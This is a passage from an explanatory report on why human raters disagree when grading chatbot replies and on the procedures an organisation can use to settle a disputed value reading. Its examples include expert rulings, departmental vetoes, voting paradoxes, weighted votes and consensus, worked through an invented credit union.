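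The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines two faults, giving no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels. C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer, while A seems to have scored them on the absence of overstepping. If the researchers had split the factor in two, all three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether an answer contained a disclaimer. They would still have disagreed about whether it needed one, which is the only part of the disagreement that is a conflict of values.

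In arguing that C was consistent, the paper also wrongly treats C's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. On the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw less danger. C may still have had a coherent outlook, but the evidence for it is mainly the interview and the scores for boundaries.

The disagreement among these three raters shows that expert training, a detailed rubric and a calibration session do not guarantee agreement. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" that needs replication. But three raters cannot show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, or where it comes from. The widest gap was between A and C, who both work in child and adolescent psychiatry. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted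 themselves. They also explained their scores after giving them, and may have made their reasoning sound tidier than it was.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped. They fear that ratings made after long discussion would reflect conformity instead of judgement, and that settling each dispute would force one expert to give up a defensible position. This is a good argument against pressing the psychiatrists to agree about what a chatbot should do. But A and C might still have been able to apply the same standard if a clinic had chosen one of theirs and asked them to use it.

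### Signal or noise

Researchers who collect labels have long argued about whether to keep disagreement as information or remove it as noise. CrowdTruth, a method for collecting labels from many online workers, is an early example of the first view. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. They consider the spread of a crowd's labels useful because it shows the range of reasonable interpretations.

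CrowdTruth still put some disagreement down to careless workers. *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data* (2017) describes a triangle of sentence, label and worker. An unclear sentence or an ambiguous label makes workers disagree more, so the researchers allow for both before they decide a worker is careless. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) sets out separate quality measures for each corner of the triangle. At the credit union, this would mean asking whether a member's chat message was confusing before blaming the teller for an odd verdict on the reply.

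Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues. They call treating disagreement as technical noise a fallacy that leads into a "consensus trap". In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that dataset builders should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even where it doesn't improve a model's performance, because it reflects the plurality of human values.

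Xu and colleagues exclude plain mistakes from this. They cite a study of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. But Xu and colleagues concede that no one can yet reliably separate error from legitimate variation, so the estimate is uncertain.

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that careful preparation can remove much of the noise in raters' judgements. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study in which the organisers examine every disagreement. They also distinguish tasks by how subjective they are. If people count the words in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they classify an ambiguous image, some disagreement is reasonable. If they identify sexist language, they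 have to draw on their own beliefs, and disagreement is worth recording.

Kraus and Kroll do not measure how much noise their advice removes, but their case study suggests that a lot of disagreement can remain after following it. Participants decided whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based response. Everyone saw an example and did a practice question first, and the researchers excluded six of the 86 participants for failing an attention check. Among the remaining 80, alpha was only 0.21. Two automatic filters had disagreed on all 50 questions, so the questions were probably harder than average.

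Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. The credit union would run the same risk with "lists every fee".

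Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, raise a different doubt, which is that people's choices can seem arbitrary even when the relevant principles all point the same way. They studied two datasets in which people had chosen the better or safer of two AI answers. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. This gave three kinds of pair:

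- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other. For example, someone who is always tired might get an answer that sends them to a doctor, which is prudent, or one that calms them down.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Conflict occurred in only 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was consensus, human choices went against it 28.9% of the time in one dataset and between 14% and 20% of the time in the other, which recorded three kinds of choice. Buyl and colleagues call these departures from consensus arbitrariness, and compare the power of people who label AI answers to that of judges in a court with no proper rules.

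"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the evidence. Neither dataset was built on these 21 principles, so the people choosing between answers were not disobeying them. A choice made for a good reason that wasn't on the list would count as arbitrary. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favours. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but in the first dataset DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. Some of the human figure therefore probably reflects disagreement with GPT-4o about the principles.

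Sorting disagreements by cause is still useful on a small scale. The organisers at the credit union can list the readings that came up in the workshop and note which verdict each one supports. If every reading supports a pass and one person fails the reply, that person either made a mistake or has a reason nobody has written down. If the readings support different verdicts, the organisers should expect people to disagree, and the disagreement is no reason to suspect carelessness.

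The two sides of the debate are closer than they appear. Xu and colleagues accept that some disagreement is error, and Kraus and Kroll accept that some of it is worth keeping. They don't settle how much of the disagreement in a particular test is of each kind, which the organisers can find out only by looking into the disagreements one by one. Even if the organisers preserve the disagreement, the credit union still has to decide which replies its chatbot should give.

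### Asking for a rater's own view or for a given one

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends partly on what the raters had to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive rating. In descriptive rating, people give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive rating, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive rating, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive rating.

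Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
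| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition did not. People who received the short definition disagreed about mostly the same posts as people who gave their personal views. They seem to have filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions, although their task was to apply criteria.

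A value statement is even shorter, so if the credit union asks raters whether a reply "is straight with members", they will give their personal views, even if the credit union believes they are applying its policy. Röttger and colleagues warn that such mixed instructions produce labels that neither record people's beliefs properly nor reflect one belief consistently.

Before the ruling, the credit union needs descriptive rating, which shows what its staff and members think the value requires. A low kappa at this stage does not indicate poor rating. Some verdicts may still be mistakes, but these are hard to detect without an official answer to compare them with. After the ruling, the credit union needs prescriptive rating, in which raters apply the chosen reading. Röttger and colleagues would treat any disagreement here as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines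 are inadequate. A teller who thinks the ruling is wrong should still label replies by it, and needs another way to object.

Prescriptive rating has its own drawbacks. No guidelines can cover every case, so raters will sometimes have to use their own judgement. Writing the guidelines also means choosing one belief, and the writers may disregard people who had no part in the choice. But written guidelines let anyone see and challenge the belief the organisation chose. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a reading consistently, but it doesn't measure how many of them agreed with it.

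### A diagnosis at the credit union

The workshop at the invented credit union left one case in dispute. Eleven participants would pass the loan reply that lacks a warning, and nine would fail it. The organisers now question everyone privately, starting with the explanations for the disagreement that are easiest to check.

| Check | What the organisers do | What they find | Pass–fail |
|---|---|---|---|
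| Task | Ask each person what they judged and which question they answered | One person failed the reply because the loan was bad. Another passed it because it met the draft criteria, but thinks it shouldn't pass. Both change their verdicts | 11–9 |
| Wording | Ask what change to the reply would change the verdict | Three who failed it only want the total cost to come before the monthly payment. Nobody objects, so the organisers revise the criterion and the reply | 14–6 |
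| Facts | Have a debt specialist show what the member would pay with and without the loan | Two who passed the reply now want a warning | 12–8 |
| Values | Have everyone rate the reply under both drafts, then say which draft the credit union should use | All 20 agree that it passes under the draft without a warning and fails under the other. They still disagree about which draft to use | 12–8 |

The first check leaves the total at 11 to nine although two people have changed sides, so the organisers need to track individual verdicts.

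The organisers shouldn't decide by themselves that a verdict was a mistake, because they could easily dismiss a member's inconvenient objection as a misunderstanding of the task. It is safer to count a verdict as an error only if the person who gave it withdraws it after seeing the problem. The same caution applies to the other labels, since coders in the MultEval study often disagreed about which type of dispute they were looking at.

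By the last check, everyone understands the words and has the same figures. The eight who want a warning believe being straight includes telling members when a loan looks like a bad deal, while the 12 who don't want one believe respect means giving members the facts and letting them judge. There are staff and members on both sides. The organisers provisionally record the dispute as a conflict of values, because a new fact or a better draft might still change someone's mind. More training or clearer wording won't settle it, so somebody has to rule on it.

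## Ways of settling a disputed reading

At the invented credit union, 12 of the 20 workshop participants would accept the reply about the consolidation loan without a warning, and eight would not. The credit union could let one person rule, divide the questions among departments, take a vote, give some votes more weight, or look for a ruling everyone can accept. These procedures differ in what they require and how they fail, and they can produce different rulings from the same 20 opinions. Whether the person or group who rules has the right to do so is a separate question, because a procedure can run smoothly even when they don't.

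### One designated expert

The simplest procedure is to appoint one person whose verdict is final. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, July 2025), an entry in a guide to testing language models, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies and calls the person a "benevolent dictator". A company with a mental health chatbot might appoint a psychologist, and one that automates customer support might appoint its customer service director. With a single judge, there are no conflicting labels to reconcile, and the team avoids the paralysis of having too many people involved. A companion entry, *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, adds that an expert knows things about users that no rubric can fully capture, and that a sole decision-maker keeps the standard consistent.

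Large organisations, and those that work across several fields or cultures, may need several raters instead of one expert. The raters should then measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. According to hamel.dev, one expert is often enough even in these organisations. A company that thinks it needs five experts to judge a single exchange may have given its product too broad a scope.

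That last remark doesn't fit the credit union. Even if the chatbot only answered one question about one loan, six parties would still have a view on its reply. The advice works best where quality depends on knowledge that one person can master. A debt specialist can say what the loan will cost, but no profession has special knowledge of whether being straight with people includes volunteering an opinion.

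Chiang and colleagues object that criteria written by one person contain that person's assumptions and priorities. If the credit union appoints one of the 12, replies without a warning will pass, and if it appoints one of the eight, they will fail. Either way, the results will have one verdict per reply and no record of disagreement, and nobody can calculate kappa for a single rater. The three psychiatrists who scored the same chatbot answers differed in strictness, so a clinic's opinion of its chatbot could depend on which of them it appointed.

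Defenders of the advice can reply that hamel.dev calls for the expert, its "benevolent dictator", to take input from others while still driving the process. This answers part of the objection, because an expert who has read the workshop's grid of verdicts and reasons will know about the minority. But the expert has no duty to tell anyone else. The credit union could require the expert to write a short ruling that records how people split and the best reason on the losing side.

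The arrangement also depends heavily on that one person. If much of the standard exists only in the expert's head, the credit union loses it when the expert leaves. hamel.dev suggests asking experts to think aloud while they review a handful of conversations, which can bring out a good deal of what they know in an hour. The expert must also want the job. Szymanski and colleagues list motivation and trust among the difficulties of involving experts in designing and testing language models.

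### Dividing the questions among departments

An organisation can let each department decide the questions it knows best, rather than have one person decide everything. At the credit union, legal could veto any reply that would break the law, compliance could decide which costs a reply must disclose, and frontline staff could decide on tone. Most rulings would then take one short conversation inside a department.

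Giving several departments a veto makes a test stricter than any one of them would make it alone. The legal department, for example, can fail a reply but can't pass one that another department rejects. If five departments each veto 10% of replies, independently of one another, only 59% of replies pass, although each department would accept 90%.

Deciding which department a question belongs to is harder. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I'm sorry this has been such a hard year for you." The tellers consider this a matter of tone, but a lawyer may see an apology that the member could later quote as an admission of fault. The warning about the loan is even harder to assign. Legal may treat "this loan would probably leave you worse off" as financial advice, and so as a legal question. Tellers may think it is how a decent person talks to someone in trouble. The ethics officer may consider it a matter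 of honesty, which is on neither department's list. Since everyone can guess how each department would rule, people who disagree about the warning are likely to disagree about who should decide on it.

If legal alone decides what counts as a legal question, it can extend its veto to anything that makes it nervous. The lawyers in the PolicyPad workshops, for instance, considered empathetic replies undesirable, which is a view about tone. The credit union could require legal to name the rule that a reply would break, and ask someone outside both departments to settle doubtful cases. But legal may be unsure whether a warning counts as regulated advice, so someone would still have to decide where the boundary lies.

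Departments can produce an absurd result even when their boundaries are clear. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies groups that give some members the right to decide particular questions because they have expert knowledge or are most affected by the answer. The paper proves that, under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more people or subgroups can conflict with the principle that a group should accept whatever all its members accept.

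Suppose the credit union's legal department decides whether a reply must include the full loan disclosure, and frontline staff decide whether it must fit on one phone screen. Both know that the disclosure doesn't fit on one screen, so they agree that the credit union cannot demand both. Legal would keep the disclosure and give up the length limit, while frontline staff would do the reverse. Each department rules only on its own question, so the credit union ends up with both requirements despite that agreement, and every reply fails the test.

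Dietrich and List show that a group can escape the conflict if its members' judgements or rights meet special conditions. The credit union could state in advance that the disclosure takes priority when the two requirements conflict. To do this, it needs to look for such conflicts when it divides up the questions. Running the model under all the departments' criteria at once would reveal many of them.

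### Voting on the parts or on the verdict

A vote is quick once people know the cases, and it gives everyone an equal say. At the credit union, a vote on the warning alone would split 12 to eight. Korn and Welty note that testers often reduce such a split to the most common label, so the credit union should record the count alongside the ruling.

Voting can give conflicting results when a verdict depends on more than one question. Suppose a reply from a credit union's chatbot must be both straight and respectful to pass. The chatbot answers a member kindly, lists the costs of a loan and adds that the loan is probably a bad idea. Legal, frontline and ethics have one vote each. Legal finds the reply straight, because the figures support it, but disrespectful, because it comments on a choice that belongs to the member. Frontline staff find it respectful but not straight, because it leaves out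 that the credit union could lower the payments on the member's existing loan. Ethics finds it both. The reply therefore wins a two-to-one majority on each question, although only ethics thinks it should pass.

| | Straight? | Respectful? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Yes | No | No |
| Frontline | No | Yes | No |
| Ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each part and derives the verdict from those votes, the reply passes. If each department reaches its own verdict and the group counts the verdicts, the reply fails by two votes to one. The three majorities contradict one another even though each department has reasoned correctly.

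*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars already knew it from courts with several judges. A court might have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges may doubt that there was a valid contract, another may doubt that the defendant broke it, and the third may accept both points. A majority then affirms each point, but only one judge would find the defendant liable.

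When a question has three parts, a majority can accept each part even though everyone rejects the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these points, so every point has a majority of two to one, but all three oppose the purchase. A rubric with three criteria could likewise pass a reply that every rater would fail.

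A testing team may choose between the two methods without realising it. If its software takes the majority label for each criterion and passes the replies that meet them all, the team is voting on the parts. If the software first works out each rater's overall verdict, the team is voting on verdicts. Suppose three raters each find 70% of replies straight and 70% respectful, and all these judgements are independent. Voting on the parts then gives a pass rate of 61%, and voting on verdicts gives 49%. Real raters agree more than independent ones would, so the gap would usually be smaller.

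No cleverer way of counting removes the problem. List and Pettit consider every possible rule for turning people's yes-or-no answers to linked questions into answers for the group, and set three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of answers, as long as each person's own answers are consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who gave which answer.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

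They prove that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The table shows why. "Straight", "respectful" and "fails" each have two supporters out of three, so a rule that meets the conditions must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group concludes that the reply has both required qualities and still fails. If it rejects them, the group concludes that the reply is neither straight nor respectful but doesn't fail.

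A group therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It can drop anonymity and let one person decide, as with the designated expert. List and Pettit point out that this person's power could be limited to cases where the majorities conflict, with a right of appeal for members who think the person has used it badly. Or the group can drop systematicity by voting only on the parts, but it then has to agree on which questions are the parts. A teller who is surer that a reply should fail than about what "straight" means may also want to reason backwards from the verdict.

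A group with an odd number of members can also get consistent answers from majority voting if its members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. This happens when some raters are simply stricter than others. No such line exists in the table, because legal and frontline are strict about different things.

Finally, the group can require a larger majority and leave open any question on which neither side reaches it. With k linked questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the voters rules out contradictions. For three questions this is more than two thirds, or at least 14 of the credit union's 20 participants. Neither the 12 who don't want a warning nor the eight who do would reach that threshold.

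For a behavioural test, voting on the parts has the practical advantage of producing criteria that raters can apply to the next reply. A vote on verdicts is still a useful check. If most people would fail a reply that meets every criterion, the group should find out why before it accepts the result. Here the tellers' objection could become a new criterion, "mentions cheaper options the credit union offers", and the reply would fail for a reason that everyone can see.

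### Weighted votes and the food charity

Equal votes may seem unfair when a decision affects some people far more than others, or when some know far more about it. The best-documented attempt to build unequal votes into an algorithm is *WeBuildAI* (2019), for which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect surplus food from shops and other donors and drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of these organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food where people needed it most could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

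The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. They built a model of each person's judgement and let the models vote:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other factors, and chose who should get the food. Software used the choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
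2. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule.
3. The 15 who completed the study saw how both models worked and where they disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model based on their comparisons and five chose their own rule.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. With m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and none to its last. The recipient with the most points wins. This method is called the Borda rule.
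5. A member of staff sees the top 12 recipients, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

The participants also set the weights. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals, which gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Most participants gave staff the largest share because they ran the operation and knew the most about it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors a share that was the smallest or tied for smallest, since donors have no further part once the food leaves the building. Each group's votes were split equally among its members' models, so with three staff and six donors, one staff member's model counted more than eight times as much as one donor's.

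Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68 (0 means everyone gets the same and 100 means one recipient gets everything). The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poorer areas. The simulation compared the algorithm only with the staff's choices and with random ones, so it doesn't show that these weights were better than any others.

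The study also shows some drawbacks. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the first session or two, but their models still counted in the vote. The people who ate the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. The credit union would do something similar if it let tellers vote on behalf of members in arrears.

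How the researchers asked for people's views affected the answers. One staff member's scoring rule favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short trips, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She decided the model based on those choices was more realistic. One volunteer considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less once she saw how little its staff cared about the factors that mattered most to her. Others became more sympathetic to the charity after trying to make its decisions themselves.

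WeBuildAI's voting scheme remains influential as an idea. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which concerns AI systems built from many contributors' models, names it as one way to govern such systems, but the paper's researchers assembled and ran their own centrally.

The credit union has few enough disputes for people to vote in person, but it would still have to decide how much weight each vote carries, and that can decide the outcome. Suppose the 12 people who don't want a warning are nine employees and three members, and the eight who do are one employee and seven members. With equal votes, the side against a warning wins by 60% to 40%. If the members as a group hold 70% of the vote, because they bear the consequences, the side for a warning wins by 52% to 48%. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the verdicts can choose ones that produce the ruling they want.

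If the credit union uses the Borda rule, the result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose it adds a third option, a much sterner warning that is nobody's first choice. The 12 rank the no-warning option first, the mild warning second and the stern one last. The eight rank the mild warning first, the stern one second and the no-warning option last. The mild warning wins with 28 points, against 24 for the no-warning option and eight for the stern warning. Because 12 of the 20 people prefer no warning to the mild one, the mild warning would have lost if the stern one had not been listed.

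### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on reasons

Voting leaves a losing side, which consensus is meant to avoid. A group may reach consensus more easily if its members don't try to agree on principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, and leave fundamental principles open. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more particular. He considers this a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect.

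People usually agree on an abstract value statement and then disagree about cases. The 20 participants at the credit union could instead set aside whether the chatbot should ever warn members and consider a loan whose fees exceed all the interest it would save. They might all agree that the reply should say so. The ethics officer would want it for the sake of honesty, the lawyer to prevent a later complaint, and the product manager to keep members from leaving. They could all accept the narrow explanation that the loan costs more than it saves.

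They might then consider a loan that costs somewhat more in total but lowers the monthly payment enough for the member to keep up. The ethics officer may still want a warning, while a teller may think a warning would frighten the member away from the only arrangement that could work. By going through cases like these, the group can narrow a general dispute about warnings to one about loans with mixed effects.

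The drawback of a list of agreed cases is that a test also has to deal with replies nobody has discussed. Court judges can argue about whether a new case resembles an old one, but a rater or an LLM judge with only the list has to guess which feature mattered, and may choose one no participant had in mind. The credit union should therefore write the criterion as narrowly as the agreement, for example "warns the member when fees exceed the interest saved", and mark the mixed loans as disputed.

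### Who has the last word in a consensus

Groups that say they decide together may leave the decision to one person. Chiang and colleagues held ten interviews, four with people from industry and six with people from universities, and found well-defined hierarchies. One dominant person typically had the final say on which criteria went into the test, though that person's role varied from team to team. Subject experts contributed requirements, and developers or project leads chose which ones to use. Half of the interviewees came from one project, so the pattern may be less general than the interviews suggest.

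The researchers then built MultEval, software that makes this hierarchy visible. Participants can test a change to a criterion privately, then propose it to the others with an example of a reply whose verdict it alters. The others comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The design follows a theory of consensus-building in which a group makes a proposal, sees who would commit to it, diagnoses the conflicts and revises the proposal. The theory distinguishes five types of disagreement. Two of the researchers tested how easy these are to recognise by independently classifying 40 proposed changes to criteria for a mental health chatbot.

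| What people disagree about | Invented example at the credit union | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: what the words refer to | Does "total cost" include insurance? | 0.48 |
| Goals: which outcome they want | Should a chat end in a decision or a referral? | 0.41 |
| Mental model: how a criterion will work | Will "be frank" make the chatbot rude? | 0.07 |
| Information: what each person knows | Only the debt specialist knows that the new loan runs for two more years | 0.05 |
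| Taste: which values come first | Does candour matter more than leaving the choice to the member? | −0.09 |

The coders did no better than chance at recognising differences of taste, the type closest to the credit union's dispute. These figures measure agreement between two researchers about proposals written by GPT-5, not how often real colleagues disagree. The coders later resolved their disagreements by discussion. Given definitions and worked examples, a smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, produced labels that matched the agreed ones with an alpha of 0.23 for meaning, 0.28 for taste and 0.61 for information. Chiang and colleagues consider this a positive result, but even the highest value is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Such labels are not reliable enough for an organisation to use in deciding which disputes need more facts and which need a ruling.

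The researchers tried MultEval with four teaching experts, who wrote criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The 90-minute session included ten minutes to draft criteria alone and 30 minutes to work on them together. At first the experts didn't want an administrator, and one of them said, "we're all equal." About ten minutes into the work they changed their minds and appointed that same person, who seemed to have a clear direction and whom some of them knew to be well organised.

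The experts never agreed on what the administrator's role was. Some thought the administrator would decide which criteria went into the final set, and the software did give the administrator that power. The administrator saw the job as logistics and denied being "the final arbiter of decisions". Since the group had already removed duplicates, the administrator accepted the proposals as they came in. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the experts were willing to let someone manage the process but reluctant to let anyone define good teaching for the rest while their shared understanding was still unsettled.

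This team was unusually like-minded. All four had doctorates and worked in teaching support at the same university, they had evaluated a chatbot together before, and some belonged to the same professional organisations. Their few disagreements were mostly about matters such as how to name the criteria. Chiang and colleagues call this a best-case scenario. One expert said they would have objected to a criterion that was "deeply against my own pedagogical philosophy", but none came up, so the study doesn't show how the group would have handled one. In a real conflict, if the administrator accepted every proposal, whoever submitted the last one would decide the outcome.

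Seeking consensus takes up everyone's time in each round, and it favours people who can wait. While the credit union's participants talk, the chatbot goes on answering members without a warning, so those who like it that way lose nothing by refusing to agree. An interim rule, such as having the chatbot refer loan questions to a branch until the group has finished, would reduce this advantage. hamel.dev advises teams with several raters to discuss their differences and refine the rubric until agreement is consistently high. That is sensible when the wording is unclear, but in a conflict of values it can push a team back to "lists every fee".

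### The warning under each procedure

The table assumes the same split as above, in which nine staff and three members oppose a warning, while one member of staff and seven members support it.

| Procedure | Main cost | Ruling on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Designated expert | A few hours of one person's time | Whatever that person thinks |
| Divided authority | Drawing the boundaries and settling disputes about them | Depends on whether the warning counts as law, tone or honesty |
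| One vote each | Little, once people know the cases | No warning, by 12 votes to eight |
| Weighted vote | Agreeing on the weights | A warning, if members hold 70% of the vote |
| Consensus | Further sessions for all 20 people | None yet, so replies continue without a warning |

The credit union can combine these methods. Legal could first strike out any draft that would break a named rule. The participants could then look for loans they all agree on, and vote on the rest. If the votes on the parts conflict with the vote on the verdict, a designated person could rule and give written reasons, and a set number of participants could appeal. Most questions would be settled in the earlier steps, which take less effort, and the written reasons would help whoever later turns the ruling into labels.

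Ideally, an organisation chooses the procedure before anyone has seen the verdicts. The credit union can no longer do that for the dispute over the warning, because everyone who took part knows roughly how the others voted and can work out which procedure favours their side. It could ask people who have not seen the grid to choose the procedure for this dispute, and choose the procedure for future disputes now, while nobody knows who will gain from it.

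## What entitles someone to settle the reading

Suppose the directors of the invented credit union rule that the reply about the consolidation loan passes without a warning, as 12 of the 20 workshop participants wanted. The other eight can fairly ask why the directors' reading should count for more than theirs. Showing that everyone followed the procedure doesn't answer them, because they can also ask what entitled someone to choose that procedure.

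The eight may still have reason to accept the ruling even if they think it is wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, distinguishes whether a decision is right from whether it is legitimate. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate even if they would have convicted. The directors therefore have to show that the decision was theirs to make and that they made it properly, but they don't have to prove that their reading is the best one.

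### Five claims to authority

The directors can argue that they should decide what the value statement means, because they adopted it and will have to answer for the chatbot if it misleads someone. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a decision that others made. A member could object that the statement is a promise, and that people who make a promise don't get to decide afterwards what it meant, because a promise to be "straight" wouldn't bind the directors if they could read the word however they liked.

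The directors have a claim to the final say over the credit union's conduct, because someone has to decide how the chatbot will behave and they can openly change a promise they don't intend to keep. But they can't decide what members understood by "straight". If most members think that being straight includes giving warnings, directors who decide against warnings should reword the value statement. Otherwise members could take a score of 100% to mean that the credit union keeps its original promise, when it has quietly narrowed it.

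The lawyers claim that the law binds the credit union whatever its values are, and that they know best what the law permits. This entitles them to stop an unlawful reply, but not to choose among lawful ones. Even on questions of law, their advice is often a forecast of what a court or regulator would do, and the directors should decide how much risk to take. But nobody can ask a court about every sentence in a chat, so the lawyers should have the final say inside the organisation on whether a reply breaks a named rule, and should be heard on everything else.

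The debt specialist knows what a consolidation loan costs over its whole life, which few members could work out. That knowledge doesn't by itself entitle the specialist to decide which replies are good enough. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing better than other people to having the right to command them. The specialist can fairly answer that part of the dispute is factual. Whether "this loan lowers your payments" misleads a member depends on how long the payments last, which members can't settle by voting. That supports giving the specialist the final say on the figures, but not on whether the credit union owes members an opinion about them.

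Tellers have seen which members were grateful for a warning and which never came back. Their stronger argument for settling the reading is that nobody else has this evidence, so a criterion written without them could do harm that head office would never foresee. They might also claim that "respect" means what the branches have practised under that name for years. This is weaker, because some of that practice may exist to keep the queue moving, and a chatbot cannot see, as a teller can, that someone is close to tears. The directors should listen to the tellers and explain any disagreement, but they needn't let the tellers decide, because the tellers can pass on what they know.

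Members in arrears cannot pass on their risk in the same way. If the loan goes badly, they will pay for it for years, however well the directors listened. Their claim rests on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, which democratic theorists call the all-affected principle.

A common objection is that affected people are biased. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* describes a dispute over an Israeli committee's refusal to admit patient organisations as members. In interviews, past and present committee members mostly argued that the organisations' representatives would be biased. A court accepted that patients should have representation, but rejected the appeal because it thought they already had some. The objection is also weak at the credit union, because the product manager, who has targets to meet, and the lawyer,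 who worries about legal claims, could be biased too.

A better objection is that members disagree with one another. Some save with the credit union and have an interest in whether borrowers repay. In the split assumed earlier, seven of the ten members in the workshop wanted a warning and three opposed it. No single member can speak for all of them, so several should take part. Staff disagree too, so disagreement among members is no reason to let staff decide alone.

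Bearing the consequences therefore gives members a claim to be heard and to share in the decision, especially if they would struggle to borrow elsewhere. It doesn't give them a claim to sole control, because the directors still answer for the whole institution. Members' claim is strongest over their own loans. The chatbot could respect both those who want an opinion and those who don't by asking first, but someone would still have to decide whether it should ask.

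### Who decides in practice

A good claim to settle the reading doesn't guarantee control over the outcome. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. All of them worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees could say a great deal about how they found and measured problems, but they often admitted to knowing little about how product teams then made decisions.

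One interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into the company's testing platform, but the interviewee said that persuading anyone to act on the results was a separate matter. An applied scientist whose team had three months to work on a major product summed up the team's instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

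Ahlawat and colleagues point out that measuring a problem doesn't interfere with anyone's work, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise.

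Ethics staff had more success when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation, product quality or crisis management. One recommended using "legal as the arbitrator", because a single lawyer who says that regulation requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness saw virtually no way to get a fix made if it would badly hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", ethics work that struggles to address anything beyond compliance and quality.

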